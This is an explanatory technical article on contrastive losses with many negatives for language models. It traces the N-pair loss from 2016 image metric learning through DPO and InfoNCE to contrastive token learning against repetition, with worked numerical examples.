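# Contrastive losses with many negatives for training language models, and the N-pair loss

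## Training a text generator by comparing responses

A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. A contrastive loss with many negatives pushes a model, in a single update, to score one preferred output above several worse ones, called negatives. The best known is the N-pair loss, which dates from 2016 and comes from image recognition. Researchers have since applied it, or looser relatives under the same name, to language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece. They have used these losses to reduce repetition, rank candidate translations and summaries, replace harmful answers and fit models to human preferences.

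Take the prompt "How do I hard-boil an egg?" and four possible responses:

- "Boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water."
- "Boil it for three minutes, then cool it in cold water."
- "Boil it, boil it, boil it, boil it."
- "Microwave it in its shell for ten minutes."

The ten-minute response is called the preferred response, and the others are called negatives. The negatives fail in different ways. The three-minute response has one wrong word, which leaves the yolk runny, the repetitive one is useless, and the microwave one may cause an egg to burst in someone's face. Ordinary training uses only the preferred response. Contrastive training is motivated by the question of whether the negatives also contain information useful for training, and how to extract it.

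### The probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

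The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 make a text with probability 0.1. Since products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, researchers add logarithms instead. In this example, −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39 sum to −2.30, the natural logarithm of 0.1. Each token adds a number at or below zero, so a long response tends to have a lower log-probability than a short one, whatever its quality. Some methods therefore divide the log-probability by the response's length.

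Maximum-likelihood training takes a text that a person wrote and raises its log-probability. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the loss for a text of tokens w_1 to w_T as

L = − sum over t of log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

Each term is a cross-entropy, which here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the three-token vocabulary above, the loss is 0.41 if the correct token has probability 0.665, and 2.41 if it has probability 0.090.

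### What maximum likelihood leaves out

Probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of the preferred response lowers the total probability of the others. But the loss has no term for how bad each of the others is. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016) write in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* that "all negative outputs are equally wrong", and show that the loss measures the distance between the model's distribution and a target that places all probability on the one reference text. That target gives both the three-minute response and the microwave response zero probability.

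Before reaching that target, training on the preferred response could easily make the wrong, three-minute response more probable than before, because the two responses differ by only one word. Training raises the probability of "Boil it for" and very likely that of "then cool it in cold water" after either number of minutes, but it lowers the probability of "three" at only one position. The loss would not reflect the wrong response's increase in probability.

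*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how well a model trained this way ranks its own output. BART, a pre-trained text generator, wrote several summaries of each of a set of news articles, and the researchers kept the best and the worst by ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a human-written summary. BART assigned the higher probability to the better summary in 54.80% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The best summaries averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1 and the worst 33.48. ROUGE is a crude measure of summary quality, but a gap that wide usually reflects a real difference.

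Training a language model only on good responses does little to teach it to rank them above worse ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several language models on only the preferred responses from datasets of human choices. They then measured each model's ranking accuracy, which is how often it gave the preferred response a higher probability than the dispreferred one. Ranking accuracy did not rise significantly, which they did not find surprising because such training carries no information about the relative quality of the two responses.

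Norouzi and colleagues proposed a fix that still uses maximum likelihood. They replaced the single target with a distribution over texts around the reference, giving more probability to those closer to it, and trained on samples from that distribution. This improved both speech recognition and translation, and the best settings put much of the probability on texts other than the reference. The method does grade errors, but it does so by edit distance, which would rank the three-minute response as nearly perfect.

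Maximum likelihood has another known weakness. During training, the model predicts each token from a correct history, a procedure usually called teacher forcing (*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). When the model is used, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. For example, a model that has written "Boil it, boil it" must continue from a phrase that few cookbooks contain. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias and argued that errors accumulate quickly as the model generates text.

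It is less clear how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports an experiment in which a language model trained on Wikipedia text continued four kinds of openings of length 100: real text, the model's own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors built up as the theory predicts, the shuffled openings should have led to badly distorted continuations, but the model still produced fairly good ones. The researchers judged quality by reading samples, which limits what the test can prove. Even so, the result is a reason to base the case for negatives on the failure to rank rather than on exposure bias.

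### Preference pairs and DPO

Preference data adds a comparison between responses, which maximum likelihood training lacks. Each prompt comes with two responses, and one or more people mark the one they prefer. Chen, Malladi and colleagues say that most public datasets either use a single rater or release only the aggregated choice.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into probabilities. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r, and that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

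exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is a softmax over two candidates (the Plackett-Luce model extends it to whole rankings). Only the difference counts: rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do rewards of 102 and 101.

The older way to use these choices, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to them and then trains the language model to produce text with high reward. A penalty keeps it close to the reference model, the frozen copy of the language model from which preference training starts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, begins from the fact that the ideal solution of the penalized problem has a known form. For a prompt x and a response y,

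p(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here p is the trained model's probability, p_ref the reference model's, and β the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to calculate. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains, β times the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is the implicit reward. DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimizes

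L = −log σ(implicit reward of the preferred response − implicit reward of the negative)

The penalty has not vanished. It survives, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, in the reference model inside the formula.

Suppose the ten-minute and three-minute responses have these log-probabilities before and after some training, with β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues:

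| Response | Reference model | Trained model | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (preferred) | −14 | −13 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Three minutes (negative) | −11 | −12 | −1 | −0.1 |

The rewards differ by 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.550, and the loss is −log 0.550 = 0.598. The loss has fallen from log 2 = 0.693 at the start, when the two models were identical, and the implicit rewards are now in the right order. But the trained model still makes the three-minute response e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the other response, down from about 20 times. The order of the probabilities reverses only when the loss drops below 0.554.

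Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that this is normal. Publicly available preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets, and DPO rarely reversed an order that the reference model had wrong. Such a reversal is possible under the objective. By their formula for a perfectly trained model, if 60% of raters chose the ten-minute response, the ratio of its probability to the other's would grow by a factor of (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1), about 58, enough to overturn the reference model's twentyfold error. Real training falls well short of this ideal. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B, an open model trained with DPO, ranked 54% of pairs correctly after correction for length, against 98% for the median idealized case. They do not offer ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and it is a poor one once a model has moved far from its reference, because it is then negatively correlated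 with how often judges prefer the model's output.

DPO improves a text generator's output. When Rafailov and colleagues tested it on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated its summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a reinforcement-learning method.

The loss also constrains only a difference, so both log-probabilities can fall without changing it. If the preferred response in the table had fallen to −16 and the negative to −15, the loss would again be 0.598. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) describe a falling probability of the preferred response as a well-observed problem with DPO in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*.

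Still, comparing responses is much safer than independently raising the log-probability of the good response and lowering that of the bad one. Rafailov and colleagues tried the latter on the Reddit posts and got summaries that degenerated into repetitions of the word "when". Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, explain the collapse through the gradient of the loss. For a single token with probability p, the gradient on its logit has size 1 − p. Raising p therefore slows down as training proceeds, while lowering p speeds up. The gradient grows from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. DPO multiplies both gradients by a weight, β σ(reward of the negative − reward of the preferred response), that shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises above the negative's. When the responses are nearly identical, as in much mathematical data and in the ten-minute and three-minute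 pair, the weight hardly falls, so it does little to slow the acceleration. One differing token can open only a small gap in reward, and β makes that gap smaller still.

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that results barely changed when they varied the quality of the negatives and held the preferred responses fixed. When they improved the preferred responses and held the negatives fixed, performance rose consistently. According to their analysis, this is because the ideal DPO model reweights the reference model by how much more often a text appears among preferred responses than among negatives, so two sets of negatives that differ only in texts unlike any preferred response lead to nearly the same model. If so, the microwave response and the repetitive one are nearly interchangeable as negatives, while the three-minute response carries information.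 These experiments varied the quality of the one negative in each pair, so they do not settle what happens when a prompt has several negatives.

### Scores, negatives and comparisons

The egg prompt has three negatives, but a DPO pair includes only one. Datasets with several rated responses per prompt are common, and Chen, He and colleagues report that earlier work usually paired the best response with a random other one and discarded the rest. In an experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues instead sampled four continuations of each opening and formed all six pairs. Methods that keep more of the negatives differ in what they score, where the negatives come from, and whether the loss compares all candidates jointly or in pairs.

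The score can be a token's logit, a text's log-probability, an implicit reward or a similarity between embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and related texts get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings by multiplying them entry by entry, adding the results, and dividing by the product of the vectors' lengths. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0. The choice of score matters because a model can learn to tell good texts from bad in its embeddings without becoming more likely to write the good ones.

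Negatives can come from people, another model or the model being trained. In *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025) tried four kinds that are easy to produce: the model's own continuations, the responses to other prompts in the same batch, the correct response with some tokens resampled, and the correct response cut off early. They trained with eleven negatives for each human-written response, then had GPT-3.5 compare the model's responses to everyday instructions with human ones. A 3-billion-parameter model won 64.3% of comparisons when the negatives were its own continuations, ranked by cosine similarity to the human response, and 56.0% without the ranking. DPO, with a single deliberately unhelpful response from GPT-3.5 as the negative, won 55.5%, and maximum likelihood won 50.5% or 52.2%, depending on the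 length of training. Feng and colleagues attribute part of the advantage over DPO to the larger number of negatives, but the source of the negatives also differed. Eleven unranked negatives did only slightly better than DPO's one, though with a fifth of the training steps.

Feng and colleagues use a joint loss, which puts the preferred response and all its negatives into one softmax. A pairwise loss would compare each negative with the preferred response separately and add up the results. If all four egg responses have equal scores, each negative receives a push of 1/4 in the joint form and 1/2 in the pairwise form. If the score of the three-minute response then rises, the push on it grows in both forms. The push on the repetitive and microwave responses shrinks in the joint form, because the four softmax shares must sum to one, but stays the same in the pairwise form.

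## The N-pair loss in image recognition

The best-known name for the joint form, the N-pair loss, comes from work on photos of faces, cars and products. In metric learning, a neural network turns each image into an embedding, and training moves embeddings of the same class closer together and those of different classes further apart. A class might be one person or one model of car. The trained network also works on classes that were absent from training, because it can identify a new face by finding the nearest embedding among labelled photos. The image to match is the query, another image of its class is the positive (the counterpart of the preferred response), and images of other classes are the negatives.

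### One negative at a time

The contrastive loss takes two images at a time. If f_i and f_j are their embeddings, the loss is

‖f_i − f_j‖² for two images of the same class

max(0, m − ‖f_i − f_j‖)² for two images of different classes

The double bars stand for distance, and m is the margin. Training pulls two photos of the same person together no matter how close they already are, and pushes photos of two different people apart until the distance between them reaches m.

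The triplet loss compares two distances from the same query:

L = max(0, ‖f − f⁺‖² − ‖f − f⁻‖² + m)

Here f, f⁺ and f⁻ are the embeddings of the query, the positive and the negative. The loss is zero when the negative's squared distance from the query exceeds the positive's by at least the margin. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative, the sum is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.2 = −0.2, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from these three images.

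Sohn (2016), in *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective*, attributed part of the slowness of triplet training to the fact that, late in training, most randomly chosen negatives are already far enough away to produce no error. He also objected that each update moves the query away from one class and ignores the rest. For example, an update that separates a Beetle from a Mini may leave the Beetle right next to a Fiat 500. These mistakes should even out over enough random triplets, but single updates are unstable.

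The usual remedy was to search for hard negatives, which takes a lot of computation because the network must embed many images that training then discards. Song, Xiang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Metric Learning via Lifted Structured Feature Embedding*, found that training on only the hardest negative led the network to a poor solution from which it did not recover. They replaced the maximum over negatives with a smooth substitute, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so that every nearby negative contributed.

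### A softmax over images

Sohn's loss also uses many negatives at once, but he derived it from classification. The score of a candidate is the dot product of its embedding with the query's, which is their cosine similarity before the division by the vectors' lengths. Let s_p be the positive's score and s_i the score of negative i. A softmax over the positive and N − 1 negatives gives the positive the probability

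p = exp(s_p) / (exp(s_p) + sum over i of exp(s_i))

The cross-entropy loss is −log p. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s_p) turns it into

L = log(1 + sum over i of exp(s_i − s_p))

Sohn called this the (N+1)-tuplet loss, after the query, the positive and the N − 1 negatives. It is the same cross-entropy that trains a language model to predict the next token, with a few images in place of the vocabulary. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed vector for each class, but this loss uses the embedding of another image instead, so the network can handle new classes.

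With one negative, the loss is log(1 + exp(s_i − s_p)), or −log σ(s_p − s_i), the function that DPO applies to two implicit rewards. Sohn showed that, under mild assumptions, the same embeddings minimize this loss and a triplet loss without a margin. He argued for more negatives because the ideal softmax would contain an image from every class. That is too many to fit in memory, but the sum over N − 1 negatives approximates the full sum, more closely as N grows.

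### N pairs in a batch

In a naive implementation of the loss, a batch of N queries, each with its own positive and N − 1 negatives, needs (N+1)N embeddings. For N = 192, that is 37,056 passes through the network.

Sohn's solution was to draw two images from each of N different classes and share them. Take three pairs: two photos of a Beetle, two of a Mini and two of a Fiat 500. The first Beetle photo is a query, and the second is its positive. The second Mini photo and the second Fiat photo are its negatives, while also serving as positives for their own queries. Six embeddings do the work of twelve. In general the batch needs 2N embeddings, or 384 for N = 192, and the rest is cheap arithmetic on dot products. These are in-batch negatives, and the combination of the tuplet loss with this batch is the N-pair loss:

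L = (1/N) × sum over i of log(1 + sum over j ≠ i of exp(f_i·f_j⁺ − f_i·f_i⁺))

Sohn also tried a pairwise form on the same batches, which he called one-vs-one:

L = (1/N) × sum over i of sum over j ≠ i of log(1 + exp(f_i·f_j⁺ − f_i·f_i⁺))

Both average over the queries, but the second adds up its terms over the negatives without averaging. (The name has since spread to other losses: CoNT, a later method for text generation, uses "N-pairs" for a pairwise loss with margins.)

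The construction depends on class labels, because every image in the batch other than the positive must belong to a different class from the query. If there are thousands of classes, a random batch will contain few that are easy to confuse, so Sohn searched for hard classes instead of hard images. The network embeds one or two images from each of a large random set of classes. The search starts from one random class and repeatedly adds the class most easily confused with those already chosen, until there are N. Training then draws two images from each. Searching by class guarantees that all N classes differ and requires far fewer embeddings than comparing every image with every other.

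### How the two forms weight the negatives

The gradient of the loss shows how hard an update pushes on each score. For the joint form, differentiating log(1 + sum over i of exp(s_i − s_p)) with respect to the score of one negative gives

w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_p) + sum over j of exp(s_j))

This weight is the negative's softmax probability. The gradient for the positive's score is minus the sum of these weights, which equals p − 1, where p is the positive's softmax probability. The gradient for the query embedding is the sum over i of w_i (f_i − f⁺). Training moves the query in the opposite direction, towards the positive and away from the negatives in proportion to their weights.

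In the one-vs-one form, the weight is σ(s_i − s_p). Suppose the positive scores 2.0 and three negatives score 1.5, 1.0 and 0.0:

| | Joint | One-vs-one |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Weight on the negative at 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Weight on the negative at 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Weight on the negative at 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Total pull on the positive | 0.53 | 0.77 |

For the joint form, the exponentials of the score differences are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.14. They sum to 1.11, so the loss is log 2.11, and dividing each exponential by 2.11 gives the weights. Both forms give the largest weight to the closest negative, but the weights differ more in the joint form, where the largest is 4.5 times the smallest, compared with 3.2 times in the one-vs-one form.

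The total pull on the positive differs more between the two forms as negatives accumulate. In the joint form it is 1 − p and can never exceed 1. In the one-vs-one sum, each negative can add as much as 1. If 191 negatives all tie with the positive, the pull is 0.995 in the joint form and 95.5 in the sum. Averaging over the negatives would restore the cap of 1, but it would also limit even the hardest negative to a weight of 1/191. Sohn trained with Adam, which largely cancels out the overall size of the gradient, so in his experiments the size of the pull probably mattered less than how the loss divided it among the negatives.

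The one-vs-one form can divide the push among negatives badly. Suppose one negative scores 2 above the positive and 190 easy negatives score 4 below it. Only the hard negative is ranked wrongly, but it receives just 20% of the total push in the one-vs-one form, compared with 68% in the joint form. In the one-vs-one form, the tiny weights on the 190 easy negatives add up to about four times the weight on the hard one.

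### Norms and temperature

A dot product depends on the lengths (norms) of the two vectors as well as the angle between them, so a network can reduce its loss by making the vectors longer. Doubling the length of every embedding in the example above multiplies the scores by four, to 8, 6, 4 and 0. The joint loss falls from 0.75 to 0.14, although no embedding has changed direction.

Fixing every length at 1 would prevent this, but Sohn considered it too strict and instead added a penalty that keeps the lengths small. With lengths fixed at 1, all scores would lie between −1 and 1. Even in the best case, where the positive scored 1 and all 191 negatives scored −1, the loss would be log(1 + 191 × e⁻²) = 3.29 and the positive would get a probability of only 3.7%. The loss would therefore push the network almost as hard at the end of training as at the start.

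Later researchers fixed the norms and divided the scores by a temperature. With a temperature of 0.1, cosine similarities range from −10 to 10, which is wide enough. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, using two altered copies of an unlabelled photo as a positive pair. They then measured how accurately a simple classifier trained on the embeddings could label ImageNet, a standard collection of photos. Accuracy was 64.4% with fixed norms and a temperature of 0.1, 58.0% with fixed norms and a temperature of 1, and at most 57.2% without fixed norms. Yet on the training task, the networks without fixed norms picked out the positive about 92% of the time, compared with 87.8% for fixed norms and a temperature of 0.1. Accuracy on the training task is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful the embeddings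 are.

Temperature also changes the weights on the negatives. In the example with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the hardest negative's share of the total weight on the negatives from 55% to 71%. In the ImageNet test, a temperature of 0.05 gave 59.7% accuracy, which was worse than the result at 0.1, so putting too much weight on the hardest negatives can reduce accuracy.

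### Results from 2016

Sohn compared the joint and one-vs-one forms with triplet training on several image collections. His triplet baseline used the smooth loss with one negative and no margin. Car-333 has about 165,000 photos of 333 car models, and the same models appear in training and testing. Stanford Online Products has about 120,000 photos of 22,634 products, and none of the test products appear in training. For faces, he trained on 494,414 photos of 10,575 people and tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Each batch had 144 images for cars, 120 for products and 384 for faces, whichever loss he used. In each batch of 384 face photos, triplet training compared a positive with a negative 192 times, and N-pair training did so 36,672 times.

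| Accuracy (%) | Triplet | Triplet with class mining | One-vs-one | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-333: naming the model | 70.2 | 83.2 | 86.8 | 88.4 |
| Car-333: positive closer than all of 71 negatives | 49.0 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| Online Products: nearest image shows the same product | 53.3 | 62.4 | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| LFW: same person or not | 95.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 98.3 |
| LFW: nearest face is the right person (rank-1) | 55.1 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 88.6 |

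The joint form came out ahead in every row. An ordinary classifier identified cars slightly more accurately, at 89.2%, but scored only 55.4% on the test with 71 negatives. With a single negative, all the methods scored between 96% and 98%, and one-vs-one was slightly ahead of the joint form. The joint form's advantage appears when each query is compared with many negatives.

The one-vs-one column helps separate two possible causes of the gains. Going from triplets to one-vs-one adds negatives, while going from one-vs-one to the joint form changes only how the loss combines the same negatives. On rank-1 face identification, the first step gained 11 points and the second 22. On naming cars, the first step gained 17 points and the second less than 2. A batch of 191 random strangers probably contains few lookalikes, so the face results may reflect many easy negatives outweighing a hard one. But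 random products should also be easy to tell apart, and the second step gained only 4.5 points on them.

In the Online Products row, triplets with class mining scored 62.4%, while one-vs-one with 59 random negatives scored 60.7%. This was the only case in which a single well-chosen negative beat many random ones. Adding mining to the joint form raised its score from 65.3% to 67.7%, so choosing harder negatives still helped when there were already many.

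Sohn then raised N to 320 for faces, and rank-1 accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.2%. This run used 640 images per batch instead of 384, so the network also saw more photos in the same number of updates. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues later found that large batches have a clear advantage in short training runs, but that this advantage shrinks or disappears in longer ones. If the same holds here, part of the benefit of extra negatives is faster training. Sohn reported that the joint form needed 15,000 updates to reach the loss that triplet training reached after 240,000. He seems to have measured this with the 192-way loss, which favors the model trained on it.

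In another test he kept the batch at 384 face photos but drew them from fewer people:

| People per batch | Photos of each | Rank-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 2 | 88.6 |
| 96 | 4 | 87.5 |
| 64 | 6 | 84.0 |
| 32 | 12 | 79.6 |

With 32 people, each query has 372 negative photos, about twice the 191 in the original setup, but they show only 31 different people. Accuracy fell by 9 points. Variety among the negatives seems to matter more than their number, though the comparison is not exact because Sohn had to alter the loss to allow several positives. The same kind of change made little difference on birds, where cutting the number of species per batch from 60 to 10 lowered accuracy from 51.0% to 49.7%.

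The reviewers of *Improved Deep Metric Learning*, whose reports were published by NIPS (2016), had doubts about the baselines. One suspected that the triplet networks had not finished training. Another wanted a comparison with a method that scans through negatives until it finds one that violates the constraint, and suggested that how negatives are sampled matters more than how many are used. Sohn's mined triplets only partly address this. A third pointed to a Baidu system that also used the triplet loss. With a similar amount of training data, it reached 98.65% on the LFW same-person test, compared with 98.33% for Sohn's best model, so triplet training could evidently do better than his baseline.

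Chen, Kornblith and colleagues compared the losses more fairly in 2020, with fixed norms and separately tuned settings for each loss. The joint form reached 63.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and a triplet loss with a margin reached 50.9%. Selecting moderately hard negatives raised the triplet loss to 57.5%, closing about half the gap. They argue that the joint form does better because it automatically weights negatives by relative hardness, while the triplet loss gives every negative inside the margin the same weight.

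### From neighbourhood components analysis to InfoNCE

Several reviewers also complained that the loss was not very new. Neighbourhood components analysis, which Goldberger, Roweis, Salakhutdinov and Hinton developed in 2004, already used a softmax over many candidates. It imagines that each point picks a neighbor at random, with probability

p_ij = exp(−‖f_i − f_j‖²) / sum over k ≠ i of exp(−‖f_i − f_k‖²)

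and training raises the probability of picking a neighbor of the same class. The original method learned a linear transformation of the data and used the whole dataset as candidates. If all embeddings have length 1, then −‖f_i − f_j‖² equals 2 f_i·f_j − 2, and the constant cancels in the softmax. With a single positive, the older method is then the joint form with a temperature of 0.5. One reviewer who supported the paper considered the N-pair batch its real contribution, since it made this kind of loss affordable for deep networks.

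Henderson and colleagues applied the same batch construction to text in 2017, using it to rank replies to emails, according to *Batch-Softmax Contrastive Loss for Pairwise Sentence Scoring Tasks* (2021). The replies to other emails in the batch served as negatives.

The joint form became widespread under the name InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) gave it in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They trained networks to predict the future of a signal, such as a speech recording, without reconstructing it in detail. The network summarizes the past as a context c and must pick out the embedding of the true next segment from N candidates. Their version of the loss uses a slightly more general score, a dot product with a learned matrix in the middle. They did not cite Sohn, but Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models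 From Natural Language Supervision*, traced both the loss and the batch construction back to him. Their model, CLIP, learned to match images with captions in batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 negatives.

The 2018 InfoNCE formula has no temperature, but today "InfoNCE" usually means the version with fixed norms and a temperature, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes. *Learning by Shifting* (2026), for example, applies that version to time series, with in-batch negatives and a temperature of 0.1.

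Van den Oord and colleagues also varied the source of the negatives. They trained a network on speech and then tested how well a simple classifier could identify 41 speech sounds from its output. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from a mix of speakers and included other moments of the same recording. It fell to 57.3% when they excluded that recording, but was 64.6% again when the negatives came from other recordings by the same speaker. This is probably because a network can reject negatives from other speakers by voice alone, without learning anything about the speech sounds.

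### The mutual-information bound

InfoNCE came with a theory of what the scores mean. Suppose one of N candidates comes from p(x|c), the distribution of segments that follow the context, and the others come from p(x), the distribution of segments in general. Write r_i for the ratio p(x_i|c)/p(x_i). By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the true one is

r_i / (r_1 + … + r_N)

This has the form of a softmax, so the loss is lowest when the exponential of each score is proportional to r. A perfectly trained score therefore measures how much more likely a segment is in this context than in general, regardless of the number of negatives.

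The average of log r over true pairs is the mutual information between segment and context, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are independent. Van den Oord and colleagues argued that

mutual information ≥ log N − L

where L is the average loss. Their derivation relied on an approximation, which Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, showed to be unnecessary. If the loss of 0.75 from the four-candidate example were the average over many batches, the mutual information would be at least log 4 − 0.75 = 0.64.

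Since the loss cannot be negative, this estimate cannot exceed log N, however large the true mutual information is. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a tighter limit. If the true value is 2 bits and there are 4 candidates, the first limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but the tighter one is 1.19 bits. With 64 candidates the tighter limit rises to 1.93 bits, and it stays below 2 bits for any finite number of candidates.

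The bound also requires the negatives to be independent draws from p(x). Picking negatives that already score very low reduces the loss and raises the estimate without any change in the data. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) uses this counterexample to show that the bound can fail if the choice of negatives is unrestricted. Sohn's batches also violate the requirement, because no two pairs may share a class, as do the usual preference datasets, where the negatives are responses to the same prompt as the preferred response. The joint form still works as a loss in these cases, but log N − L is no longer guaranteed to be a valid bound.

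The theory also does not seem to explain why the loss works. Ryu and colleagues modified InfoNCE so that it estimates mutual information much more accurately, but the embeddings were no better for classification. They attribute the success of contrastive training to the ratios that the scores come to represent, whether or not the loss estimates mutual information accurately.

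## Contrastive token learning against repetition

Language models trained by maximum likelihood sometimes get stuck in a loop, as in the egg response "Boil it, boil it, boil it, boil it." Loops are most common with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had it continue passages from articles it wasn't trained on. In its greedy continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in the human text.

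In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) treated repetition as a ranking error. At each position, the correct next token should score above the tokens the text has just used. They designed their method, contrastive token learning, to fix the weaknesses of an earlier method by Welleck and colleagues. It applies Sohn's joint form to single tokens.

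### Unlikelihood training

That earlier method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

L = − sum over c of log(1 − p_c)

Here c runs over the negatives at one position, and p_c is the probability the model assigns to c. The penalty is close to zero when p_c is small and grows without limit as p_c approaches 1. In the token-level version, the negatives are all the earlier tokens in the training text except the correct next one. In the sequence-level version, the model generates a continuation, and the penalty applies to tokens in repeated phrases.

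The token-level penalty reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%, and the two versions of the penalty together reduced it to 5.8%. Perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, rose slightly from 25.6 to 26.7. A perplexity of 25 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. In a comparison that used a different decoding method, beam search, crowd workers preferred the model with both penalties over the original model 82% of the time.

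Jiang and colleagues objected that the penalty lowers certain tokens without specifying what should replace them.

### The joint form over tokens

Their loss at one position is

L = log(1 + sum over i of exp(z_i − z_p))

where z_p is the logit of the correct next token and z_i that of a negative. This is Sohn's joint form, term by term. In GPT-2, the model they used, a token's logit is the dot product of two vectors: the hidden state, which summarizes the text so far, and a learned vector for the token. The hidden state takes the place of the query image, the correct token's vector that of the positive, and the recent tokens' vectors those of the negatives. The differences lie outside the formula. Each token has one fixed vector, like a class in an ordinary classifier, and the negatives come from the same text and not from the rest of the batch. These negatives cost almost nothing, because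 the model has already computed every logit for the cross-entropy loss.

The negatives are the preceding M tokens of the training text, excluding copies of the correct token. A token that occurs three times in this window counts three times, which has the same effect as adding log 3, or about 1.1, to its logit. The loss therefore penalizes the most frequent recent tokens most heavily, and these will often be commas and words like "the".

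Jiang and colleagues add this contrastive loss, with equal weight, to cross-entropy, which uses every other token in the vocabulary as a negative. The contrastive loss would not work well alone because it has no term for tokens outside the window, so an unrelated word such as "zebra" could outrank the correct one.

### One training step

Suppose the training text is "First boil it for ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." After "then", the model is about to repeat "boil". To keep the arithmetic short, let the vocabulary have four tokens, with logits of 3 for "boil", 1 for "cool", 1 for "peel" and 0 for "ten". "Boil" and "ten" are negatives because they have already appeared.

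The contrastive loss is log(1 + e² + e⁻¹) = log(1 + 7.39 + 0.37) = 2.17. The weight on "boil" is its softmax share, 7.39/8.76 = 0.84. The table gives the change that each loss would make to the logits in a step of size 1:

| Token | Probability before | Cross-entropy | Unlikelihood penalty | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool (correct) | 0.10 | +0.90 | +0.32 | +0.89 |
| boil (negative) | 0.76 | −0.76 | −0.73 | −0.84 |
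| ten (negative) | 0.04 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| peel (neither) | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.32 | 0 |

Cross-entropy pushes down every wrong token in proportion to its probability, whether or not it is a repeat. The unlikelihood penalty raises "peel" as much as "cool", because it raises other tokens in proportion to their probabilities and these two have equal probabilities. It also raises "ten", even though "ten" is a negative, because the penalty on "boil" raises it more than its own penalty lowers it. Adding cross-entropy only partly corrects this, as "ten" still gains 0.04 and "peel" 0.22. Welleck and colleagues noted a version of this problem, in which their combined loss, with a single negative and equal weights, raises every other token once the negative's probability exceeds 0.5.

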